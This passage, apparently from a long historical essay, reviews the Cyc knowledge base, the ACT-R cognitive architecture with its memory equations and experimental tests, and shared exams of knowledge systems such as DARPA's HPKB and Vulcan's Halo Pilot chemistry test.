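5. Learning of a significant accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy.
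6. People smile when something makes them happy.

Cyc begins by assuming that the person is not smiling and tries to derive a contradiction. Rules 1 and 2 imply that people love their daughters, so this person loves this girl. Rule 3 implies that the person knows she is walking. According to the scene description, she has never walked before, so rule 4 implies that she has accomplished something significant. Rule 5 then implies that the person is happy, and rule 6 implies that the person is smiling, which contradicts the assumption. Cyc therefore answers yes, and it can print the chain of steps if someone asks why.

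Each rule is only usually true, so this argument is strong but not a proof, and longer arguments are weaker. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often builds arguments of a hundred steps. If each step held 99 percent of the time and the failures were independent, the conclusion would hold only about 37 percent of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains can go wrong, and suggest using a language model to flag conclusions that look unlike anything people write.

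Finding the right six rules among tens of millions is harder for Cyc than combining them. At each step it could combine any compatible pair of statements, including those it has just derived, and nearly all combinations do not help it reach an answer.

### A thousand reasoners, and the one that never answered

Cyc stores knowledge in more than one form. People read and write CycL, and the program keeps redundant copies in formats that suit particular kinds of inference. To work out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general method would follow dozens of links from city to state to country and so on. One of Cyc's specialised reasoners computes all such chains in advance, so it can answer in a single step. Another recognises quadratic equations and applies the standard formula, and a third balances chemical equations. Cyc had two such reasoners in 1986, 20 by about 1990 and more than 1,100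 by 2023.

The reasoners cooperate through a blackboard, a shared store where each posts its results. When one makes progress, the others work on the simpler problem that remains. The program also sets time limits and does not call a reasoner whose own estimate of its running time is too long.

When its specialized reasoners failed, Cyc fell back on a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any statement in CycL. Lenat eventually noticed that the prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, turned it off around 2010, and the only effect he reported was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. This accidental ablation, one of the few in the history of these projects, showed that the most general part of the system contributed nothing.

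In exchange for speed, Cyc can miss conclusions that follow logically from what it contains, and it depends on people to fill these gaps. When a new application runs too slowly, the team shows Cyc's reasoning to human experts, asks how they avoid such a laborious route, and often writes a new reasoner based on the answer. Each reasoner is useful without the others, so this is a kind of gradual growth, but programmers have to produce each increment. Some reasoners, like the one for location, help in every field, while the one that balances chemical equations is a narrow system within Cyc.

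### The forecasts and the growth record

| Date | Forecast or claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A one-volume encyclopedia in about 150 person-years over ten years | The team changed its target to what encyclopedias take for granted |
| About 1990 | Learning by reading from about 1995 | In 1995 Lenat had high hopes for the next ten years |
| 2001 | 100 million statements by 2007, everything humanity knows by 2011 | About 30 million statements by 2022 |
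| 2016 | Cyc is essentially done, apart from specialised knowledge | In 2023 people still checked every new statement by hand |

The 2001 forecast relied on volunteers. Liu reports that Lenat expected the public to enter 10 million statements over the internet in 2002 alone. Cycorp released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc and later built a game in which players judged whether statements were true. Neither brought in contributions close to that scale, and Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017.

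Cyc's knowledge base grew from about 1 million statements in 1995 to 1.5 million in 2001 and 15 million in 2015. Guinness World Records' *Largest expert system* puts it at more than 30 million rules in January 2022. Liu calculates that it doubled about every six years, at a total cost of about 200 million dollars. Lenat and Marcus put the labour at 2,000 person-years. MIT Technology Review (2016), in *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, reported Lenat's explanation that Cyc was going on the market partly because of its "doneness". He thought most of what remained to add belonged to specialisms such as finance or oncology.

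Estimates of the critical mass, the number of statements Cyc needed before it could learn by reading, varied. A 1991 magazine report that Liu quotes put it at about 10 million, and Lenat put it at a million in 1995. In 2015, when Cyc had about 15 million statements, Lenat said the pump was 95 percent primed, which implies a threshold of roughly 16 million. Cyc has since had nearly twice that many and has not started to learn by reading. Either the threshold is higher still, or reading depends on something that more statements do not provide.

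The little that Cycorp published about reading favours the second explanation. In 1994 Lenat and a colleague reported that Cyc could parse about 75 percent of the sentences in news stories from a typical issue of *USA Today*. In 2006, when Cyc checked the output of a system that turned English into CycL, reviewers judged about half the resulting sentences correct. These figures measure different things, so they don't show a decline, but neither suggests that Cyc's reading was about to improve sharply. By 2023 Lenat and Marcus were looking to language models for help. They asked GPT-3 to put into CycL a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the French capital on a particular day. GPT-3's translation mistakenly made the date, rather than a person, the thing that touched the object. Even so, they thought Cyc might find it easier to repair the faulty translation than to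 start from the English. Lenat had expected hand-written common sense to give Cyc the ability to read, but he now hoped to get that ability from programs that had acquired it without any hand-written common sense.

### Did the pump make knowledge cheaper?

Even if Cyc never learned by itself, its existing knowledge might have made new statements easier to add, as the 1985 plan predicted. Liu estimates that a statement cost about 5 dollars between 1990 and 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. The predicted effect would produce a fall like this, but Liu gives two more ordinary explanations. Most industries get cheaper as they produce more, and a sevenfold improvement over thirty years is not remarkable. The later statements may also have been easier to write, because a company's existing business rules take less effort to formalise than common sense does.

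The project's own figures suggest that the cost of a statement depends heavily on its kind. Early on, the team estimated that one rule took about 80 minutes, including eliciting and testing it. For a database on terrorism in the 2000s, a lightly trained intelligence specialist could enter up to 100 statements an hour. Liu's figure of 100,000 dollars per person-year is about 50 dollars an hour, so the early rules cost about 67 dollars each and the later entries as little as 50 cents. A shift from such rules to such entries could account for the entire fall in cost. At 80 minutes each, 30 million rules would have taken 20,000 person-years, ten times the labor Cycorp put in, so most of the knowledge base must have been added much faster.

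Lenat and Marcus say that almost all of Cyc's statements are general rules, with individual facts left to outside databases. If so, easier material explains less of the fall in cost per statement, and better tools explain more. Outsiders cannot check this because Cycorp has not published Cyc's contents. Liu's cost estimates are also rough. Dividing 200 million dollars by 30 million statements gives nearly 7 dollars each, which is more than Liu's estimate for either period.

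### What customers paid for

Lenat's group left MCC at the end of 1994 and became Cycorp. By 2005 about half its revenue came from US government agencies and the rest from companies, mostly for software that let people search several databases with one query. Liu compiled a long list of customers but found detailed public reports on only two applications.

One application was the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which Cycorp built between 2004 and 2008. It covered more than 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. An analyst typed a question in English, Cyc suggested fragments of CycL that might match it, and the analyst clicked on the right ones. The other, at the Cleveland Clinic, worked in much the same way and helped researchers find heart patients for studies. Researchers could type queries such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", an operation on the sac around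 the heart.

Common sense did help in some projects. MIT Technology Review describes a system for detecting insider trading that found a possible case from an organisational chart. Two people had sat next to each other years before, and Cyc contained the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. In a project for the US National Library of Medicine, Cyc started from noisy correlations between patients' mutations and their diseases and looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one, for instance from a mutation through a protein and several reactions to early osteoporosis. Such a chain often predicted something else about the patient, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the database. Searching for an explanation of a given correlation was also far faster than having Cyc propose causal chains unguided.

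When asked for ways to attack the Hoover Dam, Cyc once suggested using a school of 1,000 dolphins carrying explosives, according to a 2003 news report that Liu cites.

The best evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was useful is a figure Lenat gave in 2019. He said the Cleveland project required about 120,000 new statements, but 95 percent of the statements Cyc used to answer the project's queries were already in Cyc. An architecture that works as intended should save work on later tasks in this way. However, the figure comes from Cycorp, and Lenat did not compare the cost with that of a dedicated system. Several former employees, writing anonymously online, doubted that such a comparison would favour Cyc. One suspected that experts were often building specialised solutions "the hard way inside of Cyc". Liu treats these comments as unverified rumour, but Cycorp's own speaker made a similar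 point with some pride at a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, calling Cycorp "the last surviving large expert system company".

### Verdicts on Cyc

Liu concludes that Cyc has failed. It never became able to learn on its own, its known commercial uses resemble what Oracle or IBM sells, and there is no evidence that its common sense gave Cycorp a competitive advantage. Liu's case is strong on self-learning, the one outcome Lenat forecast repeatedly and with dates. It is less conclusive on how much general competence Cyc acquired, because little evidence of that became public apart from the results of a chemistry exam in the early 2000s. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do, though several organisations had evaluated it privately. The secrecy may also have limited Cyc's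 influence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests that the system's closed nature was a reason.

Marcus was milder, telling MIT Technology Review in 2016 that Cyc had a reputation for being unwieldy but was a serious attempt to deal with the inference in everyday reasoning, which deep learning mostly ignored. He did not know what would come of it but was eager to see.

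Lenat defended the project to the end. In a 2022 history of Cyc, which Liu quotes, he argued that its hierarchy of concepts had never needed to be perfect. He gave the example of a rival Japanese project whose builders had decided that large trees have souls and small ones do not, so they had to write every fact about trees twice. This made the knowledge base longer but did no other harm. He also thought the Cyc team had wasted years looking for one fast, general method of inference that probably doesn't exist.

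The defence Lenat wrote with Marcus the following year argued that Cyc was easier to trust because it could list the steps behind an answer and the source of each statement, which a language model cannot reliably do. They conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough and that it handled English worse than ChatGPT. They proposed that the two kinds of system check each other and that Cyc generate millions of common-sense statements for training language models. This role was more modest than the one Lenat had forecast in 1985, since it no longer required Cyc to pass any threshold.

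Lenat died on 31 August 2023, as Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* records. Cycorp was still advertising Cyc to businesses in 2025. Liu wrote to ask the company who now led it, how large the knowledge base was and whether anyone had run Cyc on standard public tests, but received no reply.

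## ACT-R: matching human timing, errors and learning, 1993–2026

John Anderson and his group built ACT-R as a theory in psychology, so it has to reach an answer as a person would, in about the same time and with similar mistakes. Cyc and Soar could use any method that worked. Anderson published an early version, ACT, in 1976. The R, added in 1993, stands for "rational" and refers to his idea that human memory is well adapted to the demands of the environment.

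*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which achieves as much as we do. A system can have either without the other. ACT-R aims to be human-like, so its builders have published far more exact measurements than Lenat's team did. Most of these show how closely ACT-R imitates people on a given task, not how many tasks it can do.

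### One rule at a time

ACT-R's modules all work at once, but communication between them is slowed because each buffer holds only one item and only one rule fires per cycle. The item in a buffer is called a chunk, a small unit of factual knowledge such as 3 + 4 = 7 (in Soar, chunks are learned rules).

People sometimes seem to escape the one-rule limit. Anderson and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people named a tone's pitch aloud and pressed a key to show a signal's position on a screen. After practice, the spoken answer took 445 milliseconds and the key press 279 when people did the tasks separately, and 456 and 283 when they did both at once, so the tasks hardly interfered with each other.

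An ACT-R model reproduced this result with the bottleneck in place. Detecting a tone takes longer than detecting a position, so the rule that starts the key press has usually fired before the rule for speaking has to fire. In ACT-R, two well-practised tasks that use different senses and different muscles can delay each other by at most one 50-millisecond cycle. A later study found some interference even after long practice, most likely 20 to 40 milliseconds in the worst case, within that limit.

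### How a fact comes to mind

ACT-R gives every chunk in long-term memory a number called its activation, which determines whether the system can recall the chunk and how fast. Activation (A) is the sum of a base level (B), which depends on past use, and a contribution from the current context:

```
A = B + W1·S1 + W2·S2 + ...
B = ln(t1^-d + t2^-d + ...)
```

In the first line, each item the person is attending to has a weight W and a strength of association S with the chunk. The weights are equal and add up to 1. In the second line, each t is the number of seconds since one past use of the chunk, and d is the rate of forgetting, nearly always 0.5. Each use adds a term to the sum, and more recent uses add larger terms. The strength S is a constant, often about 2, minus the natural logarithm of the item's fan, which is the number of facts the person associates with it. A name attached to many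 facts is therefore a weaker cue for each of them.

Activation then determines the probability of recall (P) and the time it takes (T):

```
P = 1 / (1 + e^(-(A - τ)/s))
T = F · e^(-A)
```

Here τ is the threshold that activation must exceed, s is the amount of random noise in activation, usually about 0.4, and F converts activation into seconds. Anderson's group found that F is usually close to 0.35 × e^τ, so a chunk at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds to recall.

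Suppose a receptionist has looked up Maria's telephone extension three times, 100, 400 and 2,500 seconds ago. With d at 0.5, the three lookups contribute 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. The logarithm of their sum, 0.17, gives a base level of −1.77. A caller now asks for Maria's extension. "Maria" and "extension" each have a weight of one half. If the receptionist knows two facts about Maria and four extensions, the strengths are 2 − ln 2 = 1.31 and 2 − ln 4 = 0.61, so the context adds 0.96 and activation is −0.81. With a threshold of −1.5, the receptionist has an 85 percent chance of remembering the number and needs about 0.18 seconds to recall it.

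| Situation | Activation | Chance of recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three look-ups, two known facts about Maria | −0.81 | 85% | 0.18 s |
| The same, plus a look-up four seconds ago | 0.56 | 99% | 0.04 s |
| Three look-ups, eight known facts about Maria | −1.50 | 50% | 0.35 s |

The base-level equation came from a study of how often people need information. Anderson and Lael Schooler found that an item's past pattern of use predicts the odds that someone will need it again, and that these odds follow the same equation. On this view, forgetting is useful because it clears away what people are unlikely to need. Anderson and colleagues call the base-level equation the most successful and most widely used part of the theory.

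### Choosing rules and making new ones

When several rules match the contents of the buffers, ACT-R compares their utilities. A rule's utility is the estimated probability that it will lead to the goal, multiplied by the value of the goal, minus the expected time needed to reach it. Random noise affects the choice, so ACT-R sometimes picks a slightly worse rule.

This noise helps ACT-R reproduce a well-known human mistake. People tend to choose an option about as often as it is correct, even when they would do better to choose the likeliest option every time. In an experiment from 1964, people guessed which of two buttons would light up, and one of them lit up 90 percent of the time. The ACT-R model of this task has one rule for choosing each button. Both rules start with the same estimated chance of success, which is then updated as they succeed or fail. The equations imply that the model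 would eventually choose the more frequent button 86 percent of the time, with only one number fitted to the data.

ACT-R can also create new rules. If one rule retrieves a fact from memory and the next rule uses it, the system can merge them into a single rule that contains the fact. For example, someone who has learned to answer "vanilla" with 7 first retrieves the pair from memory, then types the number. After enough repetitions, a single rule types 7 when "vanilla" appears. This resembles chunking in Soar, but ACT-R introduces the new rule gradually and comes to favor it only if it works better than the old ones.

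Niels Taatgen and Anderson used these mechanisms to explain why children who have correctly said "broke" go through a phase of saying "breaked". Their model begins by recalling a stored past tense or copying the pattern of another verb. Merging the copying steps produces a general rule, which the model then also applies to irregular verbs. The stored exceptions gain activation with use, so the model gradually returns to the correct forms of common verbs. The model also explains why irregular verbs tend to be common ones, since a rare exception would drop below the threshold for recall.

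### Tests against people

In one test of the memory equations, people spent ten days practising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Each person and place appeared in either one or three sentences. ACT-R predicted that people would recognise sentences more slowly when the person or place appeared in three, that recognition would speed up with practice, and that the gap between the one-sentence and three-sentence cases would shrink without disappearing. Its predictions correlated with the measured times at .986. Anderson and colleagues fitted two numbers, but these only shifted and stretched the predicted curve, so they could not affect the correlation.

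They admitted that a fit of this kind is "postdiction", because the data came first. A harder test used a simulation of the radar screen on a US Navy ship. Sixteen people identified aircraft by clicking on them, reading their speed and altitude or requesting a radar signal, and then pressing a series of keys. Over two days, the average number of aircraft they identified in a six-minute session rose from 12.1 to 30.4, out of a possible 32.

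The ACT-R model started with the same thirteen instructions as the participants, reworded in a restricted format, and general rules for following any instructions in that format, but no rules written for this task. It then turned the instructions into fast rules of its own. At first it took 1.74 seconds between two of the final key presses, because it had to recall the next step and search the menu. By the end it took 0.30 seconds, as fast as the simulated fingers could move. Anderson and colleagues fixed nearly all the model's settings in advance and fitted only two, and its learning curves came close to people's at each stage of the task.

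In an ablation test, the group switched off the merging of rules, then the learning of where things are on the screen, and then both. Each mechanism made a major contribution to the improvement. As with chunking in R1-Soar, removing learning made the system slower but did not stop it from working.

The radar test had some weaknesses. The model remembered its instructions perfectly. It also never looked at blank parts of the screen or away from it, where about half of people's eye movements went, so the researchers compared only the glances at useful areas. Anderson and colleagues wrote that such a system "can configure itself to do any task". This is the boldest claim to general competence in their paper, but they demonstrated it on only one task, and someone had translated the instructions for the program.

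Researchers also tested whether ACT-R could predict brain activity. People learned an artificial kind of algebra over five days and solved each problem in their heads in zero, one or two steps. A scanner measured blood oxygen, which peaks about five seconds after a brain region has been active. The researchers matched three ACT-R buffers to three regions and assumed that a region's signal builds up for as long as its buffer is busy. They fitted the general shape of the signal in each region, and the model then determined how the peak and the area under the curve should differ between conditions.

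The results matched the predictions. In the motor region, harder problems delayed the signal without changing its shape. The parietal region, which ACT-R links to the mental image of the equation, responded more to problems with more steps, but its response hardly changed with practice. The prefrontal region, which ACT-R links to memory retrieval, also responded more to harder problems, but its signal shrank by the fifth day, when the model's retrievals had sped up from 650 to 334 milliseconds.

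A fourth region, the basal ganglia, did not fit. Anderson's group believed that this region, deep in the brain, carries out the firing of rules. Since rules fire at a steady rate all the time, activity there should not rise during a problem. It rose on the first day but not on the fifth, and the group had no theory to explain this. They also conceded that their proposal that all processing passes through the basal ganglia "is simply false", because the brain has direct connections between areas of the cortex.

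### A theory graded by its own builders

In 2003, Anderson and Christian Lebiere, who had worked on ACT-R since 1990, assessed how much of the mind the theory covered. Newell had twice published a list of requirements for a theory of the mind, and they condensed these into twelve, called the Newell test. They used it to grade ACT-R and, for comparison, classical connectionism, the family of simple neural networks that psychologists had used since the 1980s.

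| Requirement | ACT-R | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Better | Mixed |
| Working at human speed | Best | Worse |
| Adaptive behaviour | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | Mixed | Worse |
| Coping with a changing world | Better | Mixed |
| Combining different knowledge | Mixed | Worse |
| Natural language | Worse | Better |
| Self-awareness | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Better | Better |
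| Development in childhood | Worse | Better |
| Origin in evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Realisation in the brain | Worse | Best |

These grades rank each theory's achievements only against that theory's other achievements, so they do not measure how complete either theory was. Anderson and Lebiere had planned to give absolute marks but switched to ranking during peer review. Each theory had to receive one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", and a much improved ACT-R would have to receive the same spread.

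They gave several reasons for the grades. ACT-R had models of parsing, metaphor and verb endings, but only as separate fragments, and it was unclear whether it could process language as fast as people do. None of its models used nearly as much knowledge as a person has. A project to load a dictionary database of more than 400,000 chunks had not yet been analyzed. ACT-R had no theory of speech, imagery or emotion, and nobody had used it to model deductive reasoning.

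Early versions of ACT had mostly ignored perception and movement. The group then took estimates of eye and hand timing from another architecture, EPIC, and ACT-R could soon model driving, air traffic control and other tasks in which the world keeps changing. The new module fairly clearly widened the range of a system that was already useful, but the group had to redesign the goal and memory components to work like the senses. Anderson and Lebiere expected similar upheavals as they studied the brain further.

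Taatgen objected in *Poppering the Newell Test* (2004) that the test's list of criteria rewards a theory for how much it covers rather than for ruling out false predictions. This is a serious objection to a theory of human cognition, but it matters less for a machine meant to be generally capable, which loses nothing by being able to do things people cannot.

### The algebra tutor

The best-known practical product of this research is Cognitive Tutor, a school mathematics program. It contains production rules for the correct and incorrect steps that students take when solving problems. By matching each student's work to these rules, it can offer a relevant hint and estimate which skills the student has mastered.

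John Pane of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues published a large trial of its algebra course in 2014. They paired similar schools, nearly 150 across seven American states, and randomly assigned one school in each pair to adopt the course and the other to keep its existing one. In the first year, the course made no difference to scores on an algebra test. In the second year, it raised the median student by about eight percentile points. The second-year effect was about the same size in middle schools and high schools, but it was statistically significant only in high schools.

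This is a respectable result for a course taught under ordinary conditions, but only weak evidence for ACT-R. The tutor needs an accurate list of algebra skills, written as rules, and a skilled analyst could have written similar rules without a theory of the whole mind. The tutor does not need buffers, activation equations or a 50-millisecond cycle, and it can only teach algebra. The trial also tested the software together with a textbook and classroom lessons.

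### Many models, one system?

*A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (Antoine Lenat, Cheminat and colleagues, 2025), a French study of welders' skills, reports that ACT-R had produced more than 700 related articles by 2025. The range is impressive, but a researcher typically writes the rules and facts for one experiment, fits a few numbers, publishes the model and starts again. Fifty such models are fifty separate programs written in the same language, and none of them can do all fifty tasks.

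Anderson and colleagues recognised part of the problem, writing that the choice of rules gives a modeller extra freedom to fit the data. They offered the radar model, which made its own rules, as a way to remove that freedom. Rosenbloom, one of Soar's creators, mentions two other attempts in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025): "supermodels", in which one system accounts for behaviour in several fields, and systems that learn a variety of tasks from human instruction. He thinks such work remains difficult because nobody has assembled enough knowledge and skills, the architectures are incomplete, and their mechanisms may interact badly. Some researchers now use language models to write ACT-R rules, which saves labour but does not make the resulting models work together.

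ACT-R models may not all share one architecture. Schultheis's *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures* reviewed the 35 papers from 2007 and 2008 on ACT-R's website that presented models. Seventeen of them considerably changed ACT-R's secondary assumptions, for example by altering or adding a module. Others used versions that were one or two generations old. Researchers rarely rebuilt old models in the new version, so nobody knew whether the current ACT-R could still explain everything its predecessors had.

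Schultheis also asked what ACT-R cannot do, because a good fit explains little if ACT-R could fit the opposite result equally well. He programmed it to imitate two kinds of universal computer, which can in principle carry out any computation. Newell had considered this ability necessary for intelligence, and Anderson and Lebiere had listed it among ACT-R's strengths. Schultheis objected that ACT-R can do the same computation in many ways, at very different speeds, whereas the human mind presumably has only its own ways of doing it. However, his programs do not fit human data, and a modeller who relies on standard settings has much less freedom than they suggest.

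Cooper (2007), in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*, defended work on architectures using the ideas of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions that they will not give up and a protective belt of lesser ones that they revise when predictions fail. A programme makes progress if its revisions let it explain more than before. Cooper argued that architectures can therefore make scientific progress even if no single experiment can refute them. He also thought that Newell, who had suggested this view, had followed it only loosely with Soar.

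ACT-R fits the description well. Its hard core includes the separation of facts from rules, which has survived since 1976 and is part of a common design that the builders of ACT-R and Soar later agreed on. The equations for choosing among rules and memories belong to the belt. But the defence depends on evidence that each revision explains more, and Schultheis found that such evidence was usually missing. Even if it existed, it would show that ACT-R was becoming a better theory of people, and a builder of general intelligence would still need a single system that can do the fifty tasks.

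### Centaur

In 2025, Marcel Binz and his colleagues started instead from a language model, Llama 3, and trained it further on data from 160 psychological experiments, with more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In nearly every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised cognitive models did. It also made good predictions for experiments with new cover stories or altered rules. One system thus covered a range of tasks for which researchers had previously written many separate models.

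The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues replied that good predictions do not show that Centaur works like a mind. When they tested its short-term memory, it repeated strings of digits far longer than any ordinary person can. ACT-R would fail at this for the same reasons people do, since its memories fade and its retrievals take time. Anderson and Lebiere counted it as a success when their theory reproduced such human failures.

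Rosenbloom criticizes Centaur because its knowledge consists of masses of numerical values rather than general principles that someone could read and check. But he thinks it was sensible to begin with breadth and then improve accuracy, as Centaur did. ACT-R put accuracy first and has struggled to extend it. He suspects that improving a rough model of everything may be easier than extending exact models of a few things, although he thinks neither approach has yet produced a single system highly accurate across many fields.

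## Knowledge systems sit the same exam, 1997–2010

The builders of Soar, ACT-R and Cyc mostly chose their own tests. Newell's group picked the 24 tasks it ran on Soar, Anderson's group often fitted its models to data it already had, and Cycorp published very little. People who pick the task tend to pick one their system can do. A shared exam removes that choice, because several teams get the same material, deadline and unseen questions, and outsiders mark the answers. If the teams also start with different amounts of general knowledge, their scores give some idea of how much that knowledge helps.

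### Questions about an invented crisis

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded an early exam of this kind through High Performance Knowledge Bases, a three-year, 34-million-dollar programme in the late 1990s. The programme aimed to build knowledge bases of about a million rules quickly, largely by reusing old ones. Two teams, led by the companies Teknowledge and SAIC, built systems to answer an intelligence analyst's questions about a fictional conflict in which Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz. Teknowledge used Cyc, while SAIC took only Cyc's most general concepts and combined them with several other knowledge bases.

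*Ontology Construction Tool Kit* (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000) describes the procedure. The examiners wrote fill-in-the-blank templates that could produce billions of different questions. One question was what risks Iran could expect from sponsoring terrorist attacks in Saudi Arabia, and a good answer was that this would violate international norms and might lead to sanctions. On the first day of testing in 1998, the examiners gave both systems 110 new questions. The teams then had four days to improve their systems before a retest on the same questions and then a test on similar new ones. After that, the examiners changed the scenario and repeated the cycle. Experts marked more than 1,500 answers by hand, giving up to three points each for correctness, explanation, sources and the way the system represented the question.

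Scores rose between test and retest, and scores on the fresh batches were close to those on the retests, so the teams had not merely patched in the missing answers. Teknowledge's system attempted more questions than SAIC's. On the questions each system answered, the two earned full marks for correctness about equally often until the scenario changed, after which Teknowledge led by roughly ten percentage points. Lenat would have expected broad knowledge to help most when the situation shifts, but the SAIC system was less mature when testing began, which could also explain the gap. In the first year, SRI International, a research institute on the SAIC team, used little more than the names and descriptions of Cyc's concepts. Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues' study of reuse in that year, *Does prior knowledge facilitate the development of knowledge-based systems?*, found that some kinds of prior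 knowledge helped more than others.

Another task in the programme was to find ways around obstacles such as a destroyed bridge. In two weeks, a team from George Mason University enlarged its knowledge base from about 11,800 statements to 20,300, which raised its coverage of the subject from about 40 percent to about 80 percent with almost no loss of correctness. A rival team at the University of Southern California doubted that such growth could continue, because new knowledge interacts with old. For example, a planner that can clear mines has to treat fording a river differently.

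DARPA's next programme, Rapid Knowledge Formation, tried to reduce the need for logicians. *KRAKEN* (Matthews, 2004) describes Cycorp's contribution, a set of tools that let specialists enter knowledge without learning formal logic. Cycorp tested the tools once a year, first on molecular biology, then on rules for criticising military plans, then on terrain analysis. Matthews counts all three tests as demonstrations of usefulness, but also lists differences between what the specialists entered and the final system, including confusions between a type of thing and a single instance of it. The programme's biology test covered about ten textbook pages and used questions that were not recognised outside the programme, so nobody could compare the scores with those of students.

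### The Halo Pilot

The Halo Pilot, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company Vulcan began in 2002, made that comparison possible. Vulcan's long-term aim was a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would contain much of the world's science and answer new questions about it. Three teams had four months to turn 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook into a knowledge base. The pages covered the quantities involved in reactions, reactions in water, and chemical equilibrium. The exam imitated the Advanced Placement (AP) test, which American high-school students take to earn university credit.

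The organisers picked these chapters partly because they required no diagrams and no reasoning about uncertainty, two things the available systems handled badly. But they privately set the standard high enough to expose the technology's weaknesses, and they gave the teams four months, too little time to redesign their software for chemistry.

The three teams started with very different amounts of existing knowledge. Ontoprise, a German company, had an inference program but no knowledge base. It finished with 41 concepts and 345 rules for answering questions. SRI, working with the University of Texas at Austin and Boeing, had a library of general concepts for objects, events and units of measurement. *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues) estimates that 10 to 20 percent of SRI's final knowledge base came from this library. Cycorp started with 6,000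 concepts from the public version of Cyc, added 8,000 from the full version and wrote 1,000 new ones. Its knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either of the others.

One exam question asked what happens when someone mixes solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide. SRI's system answered it in these steps:

1. Both substances are ionic compounds, made of positive and negative ions, so this is a metathesis reaction, in which the two compounds swap partners.
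2. The products are therefore nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate.
3. According to a table in the textbook, nickel hydroxide does not dissolve in water.
4. An insoluble product is a precipitate, so nickel hydroxide will precipitate.

Each step depends on a definition or law that people had written down, but nobody had written down this particular chain of steps. The first step matters most because the system can apply the rule about swapping partners only after it has classified the reaction. Barker and colleagues contrast this with early expert systems, which often handled only one or two types of question. The exam Barker's team faced mixed too many types for them to prepare for each.

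At the end of the four months, Vulcan locked the three systems away and released 100 new questions. Fifty were multiple choice, 25 asked for detailed answers, mostly calculations, and 25 were "free-form" questions that tested understanding. Many had several parts, for a total of 168 marks. The systems did not have to read English, because each team had two weeks to translate the questions by hand into its own formal language. A committee checked that the translators had not added extra help. In one case it objected because Ontoprise had translated methane reacting with oxygen as methane burning, when the student was supposed to work out that the reaction was burning.

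Three chemistry professors independently marked every answer, giving up to one mark each for correctness and explanation. The average scores were as follows.

| | Marks available | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, correctness | 50 | 70% | about 70% | just over 50% |
| Whole exam, correctness | 168 | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Whole exam, explanations | 168 | 36% | 32% | 24% |

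UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, a summary by the Texas members of the SRI team, reports that all three professors ranked the systems in the same order. SRI's 49 percent corresponds to a 3 on the AP scale of 1 to 5, enough for credit at some good universities. The average human score was 2.82, but the comparison is rough because students, unlike the systems, face the whole syllabus and have to read the questions themselves.

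The level of performance surprised the organisers, who had doubted that anyone could build a competent system in four months. It is also decent evidence that competence within one subject comes in degrees. Angele, Moench and colleagues (2003), in *Ontology-Based Query and Answering in Chemistry*, report that Ontoprise's system covered about 30 percent of the sample questions after the team had encoded the text, and about 70 percent after further work. Many separate pieces of chemistry each allowed the system to cover a few more questions.

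However, Vulcan let people translate the questions for the systems, which in effect gave every system perfect reading. Reading and solving ability roughly multiply, as in the first section's arithmetic, so a program that could not read at all would otherwise have scored nothing. The scores therefore measure how well the systems reasoned about chemistry, which is much narrower than what a student with the same mark can do.

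### What general knowledge added

General knowledge was most likely to help in the free-form section, where the questions went somewhat beyond the 70 pages and some required a little common sense. One asked why pure water conducts electricity poorly when tap water conducts it well. The organisers wanted to see whether the extra knowledge SRI and Cycorp had brought would help here.

SRI led clearly in the free-form section, with about 13 of the 38 marks. Cycorp got only about four, calculated by subtracting its marks in the other two sections from its total. Ontoprise, which had no general knowledge to draw on, could translate only about a fifth of the questions into its language, according to Angele and colleagues.

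The organisers admitted they were surprised, given Cyc's thousands of concepts and its expressive language. They suggested that Cycorp's engineers had been unable to apply Cyc's knowledge to this challenge. That may be right, but if Cycorp's own staff could not use Cyc's common sense in four months, the knowledge was not giving Cyc the flexibility that Lenat had expected. The organisers also concluded that Cycorp had gained no measurable advantage from its much larger knowledge base. Lenat's claim that Cyc relied mostly on existing knowledge in the Cleveland Clinic project could still be true, since a system can draw heavily on old knowledge and do no better than a rival whose knowledge was written from scratch.

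SRI's lead is not clear evidence for general knowledge either. SRI was the only team to employ chemists, and its four chemists condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page list of terms and laws for the engineers to encode. The other two teams later said they would do the same given another chance. SRI also worked backwards from sample questions, while Ontoprise and Cycorp began with the text. Some of SRI's reused knowledge helped, especially the part that converts between units of measurement, but the pilot could not separate this effect from the chemists' contribution.

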